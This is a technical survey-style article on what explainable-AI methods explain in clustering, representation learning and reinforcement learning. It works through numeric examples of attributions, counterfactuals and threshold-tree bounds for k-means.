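# What to explain in unsupervised and reinforcement learning models

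## What is explained in supervised learning, and what changes without a target

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what trained models do. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set from data during training. A large neural network can have billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at them why a given input led to a given output. Researchers call such a model a black box.

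Machine learning comes in three broad forms. In supervised learning, every training example has an input, written X, and a target, written Y, and the model learns to predict the target. For example, X might be the details of a loan application and Y whether the applicant repaid. Unsupervised learning has only inputs and is used to find structure in them, such as groups of similar customers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. XAI developed around supervised learning, and most of its methods explain in some form how X relates to Y, so it is not obvious what to explain when there is no Y.

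### Explanation target and explanans

Philosophers of science divide an explanation into parts. The explanandum, or explanation target, is what is being explained. The explanans is what explains it, and an explanatory link connects the two. If a bridge fell because a bolt had rusted through, the fall is the explanation target, the rust is the explanans, and the link is causal, since the bridge would have stood with a sound bolt.

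Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, apply this vocabulary to machine learning and complain that much of the field's confusion comes from papers that never specify what they are explaining. They list three possible targets: the model's prediction Ŷ, the quantity Y that the prediction is about, and an intermediate element of the model, such as a neuron. The possible explanantia, or things that do the explaining, are the model's inputs, the predictors (presumably the real quantities that those inputs record), the dataset or part of it, and intermediate elements of the model. The link between explanans and target may be associative or causal, and a causal link tells the reader more but is harder to establish.

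In their view, what an explanation should explain depends on its purpose. A developer looking for a bug needs to explain the model's prediction Ŷ, including its mistakes, while a scientist who wants to learn about the world needs to explain the actual outcome Y.

### From a question about the world to a trained model

A supervised example shows what a complete answer looks like. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) invent a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She has real data on students in Portuguese schools, with 32 attributes for each student and grades from 0 to 20.

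Laura begins with a linear model that predicts a student's maths grade from their Portuguese grade. It predicts 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55, and 0.77 more for each additional point. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the attributes, which reduces the mean squared error on held-out students from 16.0 to 8.9. But unlike the linear model's two numbers, the network's weights can't be interpreted individually. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights.

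To get around the problem, she starts with the question and turns to the model afterwards. She asks for the expected maths grade Y given the Portuguese grade X_p, written E[Y | X_p]. This is a property of a conditional distribution, which has the general form P(Y | X) and gives the probabilities of the values of Y among cases that share the input X. She still has to work out how a network trained to predict grades is related to such a distribution.

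Statistical decision theory supplies the connection through the optimal predictor, the function that makes the expected prediction error as small as any function can. Which function that is depends on the loss, the rule that scores errors. Take squared loss and fix an input x. If the model answers c, the expected loss is

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)².

The choice of c affects only the second term, which vanishes when c equals E[Y | X = x]. So under squared loss the optimal predictor is the conditional mean, E[Y | X]. For example, if three students have identical attributes and maths grades of 8, 10 and 15, the single guess with the least squared error is their mean grade, 11. Under absolute loss the best guess is the median, 10. For classification, the optimal prediction is the most probable class if the loss counts mistakes, and P(Y | X) itself if the loss is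 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions.

Laura trained her network with squared loss, so it approximates m(X) = E[Y | X], with X standing for all the attributes. Her question concerns the Portuguese grade alone. She therefore averages over the other attributes, as they actually occur among students with a given Portuguese grade:

E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p].

She collects the students with a given Portuguese grade, such as 12, runs the network on each and averages the predictions. Because some grades are rare, she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted up or down by one, two or three points, assuming that school grades are about that noisy. The resulting curve shows that the prediction depends strongly on the Portuguese grade between 8 and 17. The confidence intervals widen outside that range.

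Her curve differs from the truth because the network only approximates the optimal predictor and because she averages over a finite sample. In this example, most of the uncertainty comes from the network. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the interval covering both errors depends on an assumption nobody can test, that the training procedure would produce the optimal predictor on average over many datasets. Still, E[Y | X_p] has a true value, and a large enough new sample of students could show that the estimate was wrong.

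### Attribution and counterfactual explanation

Laura's curve describes a whole population. Many users of XAI want to know about one case, and two forms of explanation dominate there.

Attribution treats the model as a function that turns a list of feature values into one number, and divides that number among the features. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample, the prediction is low because the concrete contains little cement and is younger than average, though a large amount of blast furnace slag partly offsets this. The simplest attribution method multiplies how far each feature's value lies from a reference value by how sensitive the output is to that feature. Another method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages how much the prediction changes when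 a feature is revealed to the model, over every possible order of revealing the features. The resulting shares add up to the difference between the prediction with all features known and the prediction with none known.

Both recipes need a number to divide, and even in supervised learning the choice of number changes the explanation. Samek and colleagues show an image classifier a photograph containing a passenger car and a locomotive. If the target is the network's raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles receive positive credit. If the target is the log-odds of "passenger car" against all the other classes, the locomotive's credit becomes negative because it is evidence for a rival class, and this explanation is as correct as the first.

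A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another result. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a person whom an AI system has refused a loan. The method searches for an application that the system would have accepted, as similar as possible to the real one and with as few changes as possible. Which changes are useful to the applicant also depends on the explanation's purpose. Freiesleben and König point out that advice on how to obtain the loan should leave out age, since applicants cannot make themselves younger, but an applicant who wants to contest the refusal may have good reason to learn that a different age would have changed the decision.

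### The model and the phenomenon

An explanation of Ŷ can differ from an explanation of Y, which is easy to overlook because the same software produces both. Freiesleben (2023), in *What does explainable AI explain?*, sorts XAI explanations by which of the two they explain and by whether they are associative or causal. Freiesleben and colleagues describe two corresponding attitudes, that of an auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, and that of a scientist, who trusts it after enough auditing and tries to learn from it. Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that in science, explaining the model is a proximate aim and understanding the phenomenon is the ultimate one.

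A two-feature model shows how the answers can differ. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, consider the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁, which does not depend on X₂. Suppose the two features are perfectly correlated, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the input is (1, 1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so a difference of 0.5 is divided between the features. If an unknown feature is sampled independently of the known one, X₁ receives the full 0.5 and X₂ receives nothing, which correctly describes the function. If it is sampled conditionally on the known one, X₂ reveals X₁ and each feature receives 0.25, which correctly describes how much an observer can learn about the output from each feature. Researchers disagree about which treatment is right. Freiesleben and König think many such disputes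 over sampling are unrecognised disagreements about the explanation target.

Even a perfect supervised model leaves some questions about the phenomenon unanswered. Laura's network can show that students with better Portuguese grades tend to have better maths grades. But an optimal predictor of Y from observed data does not generally answer causal questions, such as whether extra tutoring in Portuguese would raise anybody's maths grade.

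### Data without a target

Freiesleben and colleagues discuss unsupervised learning only briefly. Unsupervised methods estimate aspects of the joint distribution P(X₁, …, Xₙ), which describes how often combinations of feature values occur together. Laura's approach of getting from a question to an estimate is still possible "in principle", but they write that there is no theoretical counterpart to the optimal predictor. This claim holds for clusterings and most learned representations, but it is slightly too general. A model that outputs a probability density and is trained on the usual logarithmic loss does have a known ideal, the true density.

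Clustering is the division of unlabelled data points into groups, and k-means is its standard method. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The procedure then searches for k centroids, a centroid being the mean of the points in a group, that make a cost as small as possible. In the notation of Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, the cost is

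Σᵢₖ δᵢₖ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²,

where xᵢ is a data point, μₖ is the centroid of cluster k, and δᵢₖ is 1 if the point belongs to that cluster and 0 otherwise. It adds up the squared distances from the points to their own centroids. Take the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 with two clusters. The centroids settle at 1.5 and 9.5, every point lies 0.5 away from its centroid, and the cost is 4 × 0.25 = 1. A new point at 5 joins the lower cluster, because its squared distance to 1.5 is 12.25 and to 9.5 is 20.25.

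K-means minimises an objective, but the minimum cannot play the role of the optimal predictor because it depends on the number of clusters, k. For these four numbers, it is 65 with one cluster, 1 with two and 0 with four. A lower error on new students brings Laura's network closer to E[Y | X], which exists whether or not she trains a model, whereas a lower k-means objective may only reflect a larger k. In the survey *Interpretable Clustering*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write that the aim shifts from explaining predictions to explaining how the clusters formed and what they mean. They add that, with no labels to check against, researchers rely on internal consistency, statistical significance and plausibility to experts.

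Representation learning raises a different problem, because the model's outputs are numbers that no one has assigned a meaning. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the whole mapping from inputs to embeddings is the representation. For example, a network might map two photographs of trucks to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3), and a photograph of a fish to (−0.2, 0.9). A common measure of similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. It gives 0.75 for the two trucks and −0.09 for the first truck and the fish, so the embeddings are useful even though their individual entries are undefined. Rotating all three vectors by a quarter turn changes every entry but leaves every similarity the same.

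Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, compare this with an idealised predictor of prostate cancer risk that has two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor, who knows what each output means, can ask for an attribution of either one, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of treatment. The axes of an embedding don't correspond to any quantity the user knows, so there is no principled way to choose one to attribute to the input features.

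### An agent in its environment

In reinforcement learning, time enters. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its situation, and takes an action. The environment answers with a new state and a reward, a single number, and the loop starts again. The rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities of actions, is the policy, written π. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later ones usually counting for less:

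Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and the value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Picture a robot in a corridor, two steps to the left of a charger. Reaching the charger earns 10, other steps earn nothing, γ is 0.9, and the policy is always to move right. The first step earns 0 and the second earns 10, so the value of the robot's state is 0.9 × 10 = 9. One step to the left, followed by three to the right, would bring 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Moving right is worth more.

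The value of a state is the expected return given that state, so it has the same form as Laura's conditional mean. But the distribution of returns depends on the policy, while the grades of Laura's students don't depend on what her network predicts. If the robot switched to a slower policy, the value of its starting state would fall even if the corridor stayed the same.

Freiesleben and colleagues note that supervised learning works from a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning systems are built to act and can therefore assess the effects of interventions. An agent that could offer tutoring to some students and not others would gather the evidence missing from Laura's data. Designers can build such systems to support causal interpretations, but a trained policy does not necessarily support one.

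### Whether existing methods carry over

Researchers disagree about how many supervised explanation methods still apply after these changes. On one view nearly all of them do, since a trained clustering or a policy is still a function of its input. Kauffmann and colleagues rewrite k-means as an equivalent neural network so that they can attribute the log-odds of cluster membership to the input features. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) likewise attribute the similarity between two embeddings to input features. They found, without needing disease labels, that a medical image model represented chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of written annotations that appeared in both images. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, meaning a right result reached for a wrong reason. Many later systems may build on one such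 model, so the flaw can spread to all of them. For agents, Gajcin and Dusparic grant that the task is the same as in supervised learning at a high level, with features going in and a single output coming out, and they cite several attribution methods that others have taken from supervised learning to explain an agent's choice of action.

The same two authors nevertheless argue that this is not enough. In their example, an agent on a grid must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and a user asks why it moved right. The agent had picked up the blue key some steps earlier, and the blue lock lies some way ahead. The short route crosses ice, where there is a small chance of a large penalty, but the agent favours speed over safety. They argue that all of these are causes of the move, and that a map of the current state's important features omits most of them because they lie in the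 past, the expected future or the agent's preferences. A practical obstacle they add is that some methods rely on data from a training dataset, which has no natural equivalent in reinforcement learning. For unsupervised learning, Crabbé and van der Schaar raise the corresponding objection that the output has no given meaning. Their remedy, though, is to construct a suitable number from the embedding and apply existing attribution methods to it, which puts them closer to the first view than their diagnosis suggests.

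Part of the disagreement depends on what the state contains. In the standard formulation, a policy chooses an action based only on the current state, so an earlier event can affect the action only if the state records it. If "holds the blue key" is a feature, attribution can assign it importance. Future events are not inputs either; training has already adjusted the network's parameters towards actions that led to high returns. A defender of the existing methods can therefore argue that they have access to every cause operating when the action is chosen. A critic would reply that a user who learns that the blue key mattered still does not know that it opens a lock. Similarly, a bank that clusters its applicants may learn that income and age put someone in group three without knowing what group three is.

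Researchers do not even agree on what to explain about an agent. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, finds no accepted way to classify them, and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Beechey and colleagues keep Shapley values but divide what they explain differently, into behaviour, outcomes and predictions of outcomes. They argue that earlier work applying Shapley values to agents often left unclear which of these it explained.

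## Why a point was put in its cluster

When a bank's clustering puts a customer in group three, the customer may want an explanation of that single assignment. K-means outputs only a label, but attribution needs a number to divide among the features. Kauffmann and colleagues derive that number from the distances k-means already computes, and they rewrite the finished clustering as a small neural network that outputs it. The network needs no training because its weights follow from the centroids.

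### A score for one assignment

K-means assigns a point x to cluster c if x is closer to the centroid μ_c than to any other centroid μ_k. Call the other clusters rivals. The margin over rival k is the difference between two squared distances:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖².

The point belongs to cluster c if all its margins are positive, so its score is the smallest margin, f_c = min h_k over all rival clusters k.

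A squared distance is a curved function of x, but the curvature cancels in the difference. Multiplying out gives

h_k = (‖x‖² − 2μ_k·x + ‖μ_k‖²) − (‖x‖² − 2μ_c·x + ‖μ_c‖²) = 2(μ_c − μ_k)·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖².

Each margin reduces to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so it is a linear function of x, which a standard neural network layer can compute. The first layer of the rewritten network has one neuron per rival cluster, and the second layer takes the minimum of their outputs. The network's output is positive exactly where k-means chooses cluster c.

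Take the centroids (0,0), (4,0) and (0,6), and the point (1,2). The squared distances are 5, 13 and 17, so the point belongs to the first cluster, with margins of 8 over the second and 12 over the third. To divide a margin among the features, one needs a reference point at which every contribution is zero. Kauffmann and colleagues use the midpoint m_k between the two centroids, where neither cluster is ahead. Feature i then contributes

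2(μ_c,i − μ_k,i)(x_i − m_k,i).

The midpoint between the first and second centroids is (2,0). Feature 1 contributes 2 × (0 − 4) × (1 − 2) = 8, and feature 2 contributes 0 because both centroids have the same value there. The midpoint between the first and third centroids is (0,3). Feature 2 contributes 2 × (0 − 6) × (2 − 3) = 12, and feature 1 contributes 0. So feature 1 explains why the point is not in the second cluster, and feature 2 explains why it is not in the third. An explanation of why a point was put in its cluster is always a comparison with another cluster, and is incomplete if it leaves that cluster out.

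The contributions depend on the reference point. Measured from the origin, feature 1 would contribute −8 to the margin over the second cluster, even though its value favours the first, and a constant of 16 would belong to no feature. Shifting the whole dataset would also change these numbers, but not the contributions measured from the midpoint. Kauffmann and colleagues prove that, with only two clusters, the midpoint contributions are the Shapley values of the score when missing features take their midpoint values.

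For plain k-means and one named rival cluster, subtracting the squared distances one feature at a time gives the same result without the network. For feature 1, the calculation is (1 − 4)² − (1 − 0)² = 8. The network is useful when a user wants one explanation that covers several rivals, or when the clustering does not measure distance directly on the input features.

### Passing the score back to the features

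Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) attributes a network's output to its inputs. It works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it. For k-means, the total stays the same at every layer, so the inputs' contributions add up to the score. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

At the minimum, Kauffmann and colleagues give rival k the share

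R_k = f_c × exp(−βh_k) / Σ_j exp(−βh_j),

where the sum runs over all the rivals. A closer rival gets a larger share. At β = 0 all the rivals count equally, and when β is very large only the closest one counts. The authors set β to one divided by the average score in the dataset. The linear layer then divides each R_k among the features in proportion to their midpoint contributions.

If the average score in the example is 8, then β = 1/8. Of the point's score of 8, the second cluster receives 4.98, which goes to feature 1, and the third receives 3.02, which goes to feature 2. With β = 0 the features would get 4 each, and with a very large β they would get 8 and 0. The combined explanation therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with the clustering. Blending keeps the explanation from jumping when a small movement of the point changes its closest rival, but a user who wants to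 know about a particular rival should ask for that contrast alone.

### Clusters with curved boundaries

K-means can only separate two clusters with a straight boundary. Kernel k-means allows curved ones, by comparing points through a similarity function, here exp(−γ‖x − u‖²). For this case Kauffmann and colleagues represent each cluster by several points, called support vectors, in place of one centroid. The distance from x to a cluster becomes a soft minimum over its support vectors u_i:

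−(1/γ) log [average of exp(−γ‖x − u_i‖²)].

This is roughly the squared distance to the nearest support vector, with some influence from the others.

The margin is now a difference between two minima, which looks harder to attribute, so the paper rewrites it in terms of differences between single distances. For example, with hard minima, if the squared distances from x are 5 and 7 to the rival's support vectors and 2 and 3 to those of the point's own cluster, the margin is 5 − 2 = 3. We can also calculate it by subtracting each of the own distances from each of the rival's, which gives 3 and 2 for the rival's first support vector and 5 and 4 for its second. The larger differences are 3 and 5, and the smaller of those is 3, the same margin. This works for any numbers, and for soft minima and maxima as well. Each single difference is between two squared distances, so it is again linear in x.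 The network therefore needs one linear layer and three layers that take maxima or minima. In words, x belongs to c rather than k if, for every support vector of k, some support vector of c is closer to x.

Kernel k-means can be rewritten as a neural network less exactly than k-means can. The network reproduces the soft-minimum rule exactly, but that rule matches ordinary kernel k-means only if the clusters are about equally spread out. The number of neurons also grows with the square of the number of support vectors, so the authors advise keeping to about ten support vectors per cluster. For deep clustering, which runs k-means on the output of a neural network, they add the two k-means layers on top of that network and continue LRP down to the pixels.

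### How well the attributions did

One demonstration used clusters of messages posted to 20 newsgroups around 1996. The clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with an adjusted Rand index (a measure of agreement between two groupings) of 32%. The explanations made some of the apparent errors look reasonable. For example, one cluster contained a message from a Windows group and one from a for-sale group, and the explanations highlighted "version" and related terms such as "DOS" in both. These explanations show what the clustering responded to in a few chosen messages, but they are weak evidence that the clusters as a whole are good.

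They also clustered the internal activations of VGG-16, an image classifier, and traced each cluster back to the pixels. On photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, the resulting heatmaps matched the outlines better than the other methods' heatmaps did, except in the classifier's last block, where a method trained on labelled concepts did better.

The main benchmark tests whether the features ranked most relevant determine the cluster assignment. It starts with no features known and reveals them from most to least relevant. For most datasets, it fills in the missing values by sampling from an estimate of the data distribution. At each step, it records whether the clustering assigns the point to its original cluster. A better ranking leads to that cluster sooner and scores higher, on a scale from 0 to 100. The method of Kauffmann and colleagues came first in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset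 and model. On a wine dataset, it scored 87.2, against 85.9 for the best alternative and 78.4 for a random order.

On the five plain k-means datasets, though, its lead over the best alternative was only 0.1 to 2.6 points. One close competitor ranked features by their squared values, which after standardisation measure how unusual they are, without using the clusters. So on small tables the benchmark does not separate good explanations from crude ones very well. The lead was larger, between 6 and 12 points, in three of the six deep clusterings of images. In one with a hundred clusters, for example, it scored 65.1 against 53.3. In the hardest case, a thousand clusters learned without labels, it scored 23.4 with the default settings, barely above random, and the authors had to change an LRP parameter to regain first place.

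### What would have moved the point

A counterfactual explanation shows the customer how to get into another group, which an attribution does not. For k-means, the counterfactual is the nearest point on the other side of the boundary. From (1,2), raising feature 1 to 2 reaches the boundary with the second cluster, and raising feature 2 to 3 reaches the boundary with the third. Both changes have length 1, although the margins are 8 and 12. A margin is the distance to the boundary multiplied by twice the distance between the centroids, so the other cluster with the smallest margin need not be the easiest to reach.

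Other clustering methods have no such formula, and many cannot assign a new point without running again on the whole dataset. *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) therefore searches for counterfactuals by trial, using an adapted version of BayCon, a counterfactual generator for supervised models. The method scores each candidate by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the share of features left unchanged, the similarity to the original point, and the success in reaching the target cluster. A random forest learns to predict these scores and guides the choice of the next candidates.

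In BayCon the third number is 1 if the candidate reaches the target cluster and 0 otherwise, so the search gets no guidance from near misses. Spagnol and colleagues replace it with a soft score. For k-means, the score rises as the candidate approaches the target centroid. For HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves outliers unassigned, the score is HDBSCAN's own membership probability. A version that works for any clustering picks 20% of each cluster as representative points, some typical and some not, trains a classifier on them, and uses the classifier's probability for the target cluster as the score.

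They ran 30 searches for each combination of dataset and clustering method, starting from ten points. This is the share of searches that found at least one counterfactual:

| Dataset and clustering | Original 0-or-1 score | General soft score | Method-specific soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodeg, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means | 77% | 90% | 100% |
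| Customer, HDBSCAN | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| Churn, HDBSCAN | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The counterfactuals stayed about as close to the original points as before. Every target cluster had members, so there were points inside it to find, and the failures were due to the search. Ten starting points per combination is a small sample. The authors did no user study, so whether anyone finds these explanations useful is unknown.

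For k-means itself, a counterfactual can be computed without a search. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that projects the point onto the boundary between its own cluster and the target cluster. The user can hold some features fixed, such as age, and can ask for a result further inside the target cluster. The second option is useful because the nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary and is typical of neither cluster. When Vardakas and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten zero towards a cluster of twos, the smallest change produced a blend of the two digits, and a clear two required a larger change.

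The formula considers two clusters at a time, so it can give a wrong answer when there are more. In the running example, the point (2.5, −1) belongs to the second cluster, and suppose the user wants to know how it could join the third. Projecting it onto the boundary between those two gives (0.5, 2), which is closer to the first centroid than to either of theirs. The nearest point that borders the third cluster is (2, 3), at a squared distance of 16.25 rather than the 13 given by the projection. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026), in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering*, measured how often this happens. Over 26 million comparisons on ten datasets, the two-cluster projection missed the target region 19.4% of the time, and the misses understated the necessary change by 15% on average. Their method projects onto the target's whole region, so it cannot miss. The problem arises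 only when the user names the target. If any other cluster will do, the closest of the projections is always correct, because the point reaches no other boundary first.

Holding features fixed can also make a counterfactual impossible. When Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim froze a random three quarters of the features in the iris flower dataset, they found a counterfactual in only 24% of cases. All these methods treat the clustering as fixed, so a customer who follows the advice may still not end up in the intended cluster if the bank clusters its customers again.

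### Explaining a classifier instead

A popular shortcut avoids most of this work by treating the cluster labels as classes, training a classifier to predict them, and explaining the classifier with standard tools. *EXALT* (2025), a software library for optimisation problems, does this with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The shortcut works with any clustering method, and the classifier can assign new points to clusters. Hu and colleagues define explanation after clustering as building such surrogate models, which include the small decision trees that describe a whole clustering.

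A classifier can reproduce the cluster labels while using the features differently from the clustering algorithm. Suppose k-means finds two tight groups around (0,0) and (4,4). For a point at (1,1), each feature contributes 8 to the margin. A decision tree that only checks whether feature 1 is below 2 can predict every label correctly, and an attribution for that tree assigns the whole prediction to feature 1. High accuracy on the data would not reveal this error, but a new point at (1,4) would, since the tree puts it in the first group and k-means puts it in the second. Anyone who explains clusters through a classifier should therefore compare the two models on points where the features don't follow their usual correlation.

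Kauffmann and colleagues warn that a generic classifier may introduce a Clever Hans effect that the clustering does not have, or hide one that it does have. For methods such as DBSCAN, which cannot be directly rewritten as a network, they suggest fitting their kernel k-means network to the cluster boundaries. This network is still a surrogate, but it also uses distances between points to assign them to clusters, so the reasons for its assignments are more likely to be similar to the original method's.

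Counterfactual tools can give poor results even when the classifier has the right boundary. Vardakas and colleagues gave two standard tools a logistic regression with the same boundary as k-means. The tools sometimes failed to reach the target cluster, and on most datasets their counterfactuals were further from the original point than the formula's. One tool took roughly one to twelve minutes per explanation, while the formula took less than a thousandth of a second.

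Another approach skips the classifier and probes the clustering directly. *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering* (2022) proposes changing feature values systematically and recording how the assignments change, which works for any method that can assign points to existing clusters. This avoids the mismatch between classifier and clustering, but changing one feature at a time can miss features that only matter together. In the benchmark of Kauffmann and colleagues, ranking features by removing them one at a time often did no better than chance. On the wine data, it scored 77.0 or 78.2, depending on how they filled in the removed values, and a random order scored 78.4.

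## Describing a whole clustering by simple rules

A bank that wants to brief its staff on its customer groups needs a description of the whole clustering that is short enough to use without a computer, not just reasons for single assignments. The centroids describe a k-means clustering completely, but assigning a customer to a group requires using all the features to compute the distance to every centroid. Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means*, contrast this with everyday categories defined by comparing one feature with one number. For example, a very-low-calorie diet has at most 800 kcal a day, and a skyscraper is at least 100 or 150 metres tall.

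### Threshold trees and the price of explainability

Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, build a whole clustering from a threshold tree, which is a decision tree with one leaf for each of the k clusters. Each inner node compares one feature with a number and sends a point left if its value is at most that number, and right otherwise. The leaf a point reaches determines its cluster. A tree with k leaves has k − 1 inner nodes, so the description uses at most k − 1 features, even if the data has thousands.

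The clusters of a threshold tree are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The best k-means clusters usually have slanted boundaries, so insisting on a tree tends to raise the cost. The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio between the two costs:

max over all datasets of (cost of the cheapest threshold tree with k leaves) / (cost of the cheapest clustering with k clusters).

The cost of a tree is the ordinary k-means cost of its clusters. The same definition works for k-medians, which adds up absolute differences feature by feature and uses medians as centres.

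In a dataset of six points, the best 2-means clustering puts (0,4), (2,2) and (4,0) in one cluster and (3,7), (5,5) and (7,3) in the other. The centroids are (2,2) and (5,5). Four points lie at a squared distance of 8 from their centroid and two lie on it, so the cost is 32. A tree with two leaves makes a single cut, and no cut gives a lower cost than the one at x = 3.5. This cut moves (3,7) to the first cluster and (4,0) to the second, which raises the cost to 34.67. The ratio of the tree's cost to the best cost is 1.08 for this dataset.

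On other datasets, a single cut does much worse. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that there is always a cut with at most 4 times the optimal 2-means cost, and they constructed datasets with many features on which even the best cut has nearly 3 times the optimal cost. For 2-medians, the upper bound is 2 times the optimal cost, and their datasets come close to it.

### Choosing the cuts

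With two clusters, a program can try every cut, because n points allow at most n − 1 different cuts per feature. With more clusters, there are too many possible trees to try, so the program has to choose cuts one at a time. An obvious way to choose them is to fit a classifier, in this case an ordinary decision tree, to the cluster labels.

Dasgupta and colleagues give an example where this goes badly. Suppose 500 points lie near (−2,0), another 500 near (2,0), and two more far above them at (−2,v) and (2,v). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the distant pair. A standard tree learner first separates the large groups, because that cut sorts most points by label, but it also splits the pair. With only three leaves, at least one distant point must then share a leaf with a large group, and the clustering error grows without limit as v grows. A tree that separated the pair first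 would avoid this error.

Their own algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, works as follows:

1. Run k-means, or any other method that yields k centres, and label each point with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every cut that leaves at least one centre on each side. Count its mistakes, meaning the points that it separates from their own centres, and choose the cut with the fewest.
3. Set the mistakes aside and repeat the second step on each side, with the points and centres that remain there.
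4. Stop when every part contains one centre. These parts are the leaves.

On the six points above, this algorithm would not choose the cut at x = 3.5, because that cut makes two mistakes. A cut at x = 2.5 makes only one, by moving (4,0), but the resulting clustering has a cost of 39.5. The number of mistakes does not reflect how much each one adds to the cost.

It still guarantees a limit on the tree's cost. A misplaced point is assigned to another centre in the same part of the tree, so the distances between the centres in that part limit how much the mistake can add to the cost. If even the best cut there misplaces many points, then every cut does, which means that many points were already far from their centres and the original clustering also had a high cost. For a tree of depth H with k clusters, the cost is at most 2H + 1 times the original for k-medians and 8Hk + 2 times for k-means.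 With ten clusters and a depth of nine, those factors are 19 and 722.

In 2021, several groups independently found that random cuts do better in the worst case. The simplest version, for k-medians, uses only the centres. It picks a cut uniformly at random from those that still separate two centres, and repeats this until every leaf has one centre. In the example, the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 5 on either feature, so one time in three it falls between 3 and 4, which gives one of the splits with the lowest 2-means objective.

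A small example shows how much random cuts can increase a point's distance to its assigned centre. A point lies at the origin, and three centres lie on separate axes at distances 1, 100 and 100. A random cut is far more likely to separate the point from a distant centre than from the near one, because the interval between them is longer. The first cut separates the point from the near centre with probability 1/201. If it separates the point from a distant centre instead, the next cut separates it from the near one with probability 1/101. The point is therefore assigned to a centre at distance 100 about 1.5% of the time, which makes its expected distance 2.47. This approaches 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 as the distant centres move further out. With k centres, the limit is 1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1).

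Researchers suspected that this arrangement was the worst possible, and Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) proved it in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*. With ten clusters, the total distance from points to their cluster centers under the random tree is therefore, on average, at most 3.83 times that of the original k-medians clustering. The earlier guarantee was 19 times.

### Where the bounds stand

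The table gives the results in order of discovery. O(k) means at most a constant times k, and Ω(k) means at least a constant times k.

| Source | k-medians: at most | k-medians: at least | k-means: at most | k-means: at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020 | O(k) | Ω(log k) | O(k²) | Ω(log k) |
| Makarychev and Shan, 2021 | O(log k log log k) | Ω(log k), from 2020 | O(k log k log log k) | Ω(k/log k) |
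| Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | 1 + H(k−1) | about ln k | O(k ln ln k) | Ω(k), from 2021 |

The lower bounds come from datasets on which every cut raises the cost. In the 2020 construction, k centres sit at random corners of a d-dimensional cube, and each has d points around it that differ from it in one coordinate. The best k-medians clustering has cost dk. A cut on any feature separates each centre in that part of the tree from one of its points, which ends up about d/2 away from its new centre. A tree needs at least log₂ k levels, and each adds about dk/2 to the cost, so the ratio of the tree's cost to the best cost is at least about half of log₂ k, or 0.72 ln k. Gupta and colleagues raised this bound to nearly ln k with a less symmetric dataset. The upper bound, 1 + H(k−1), also grows like ln k, so the worst-case ratio for k-medians is about ln k when k is large.

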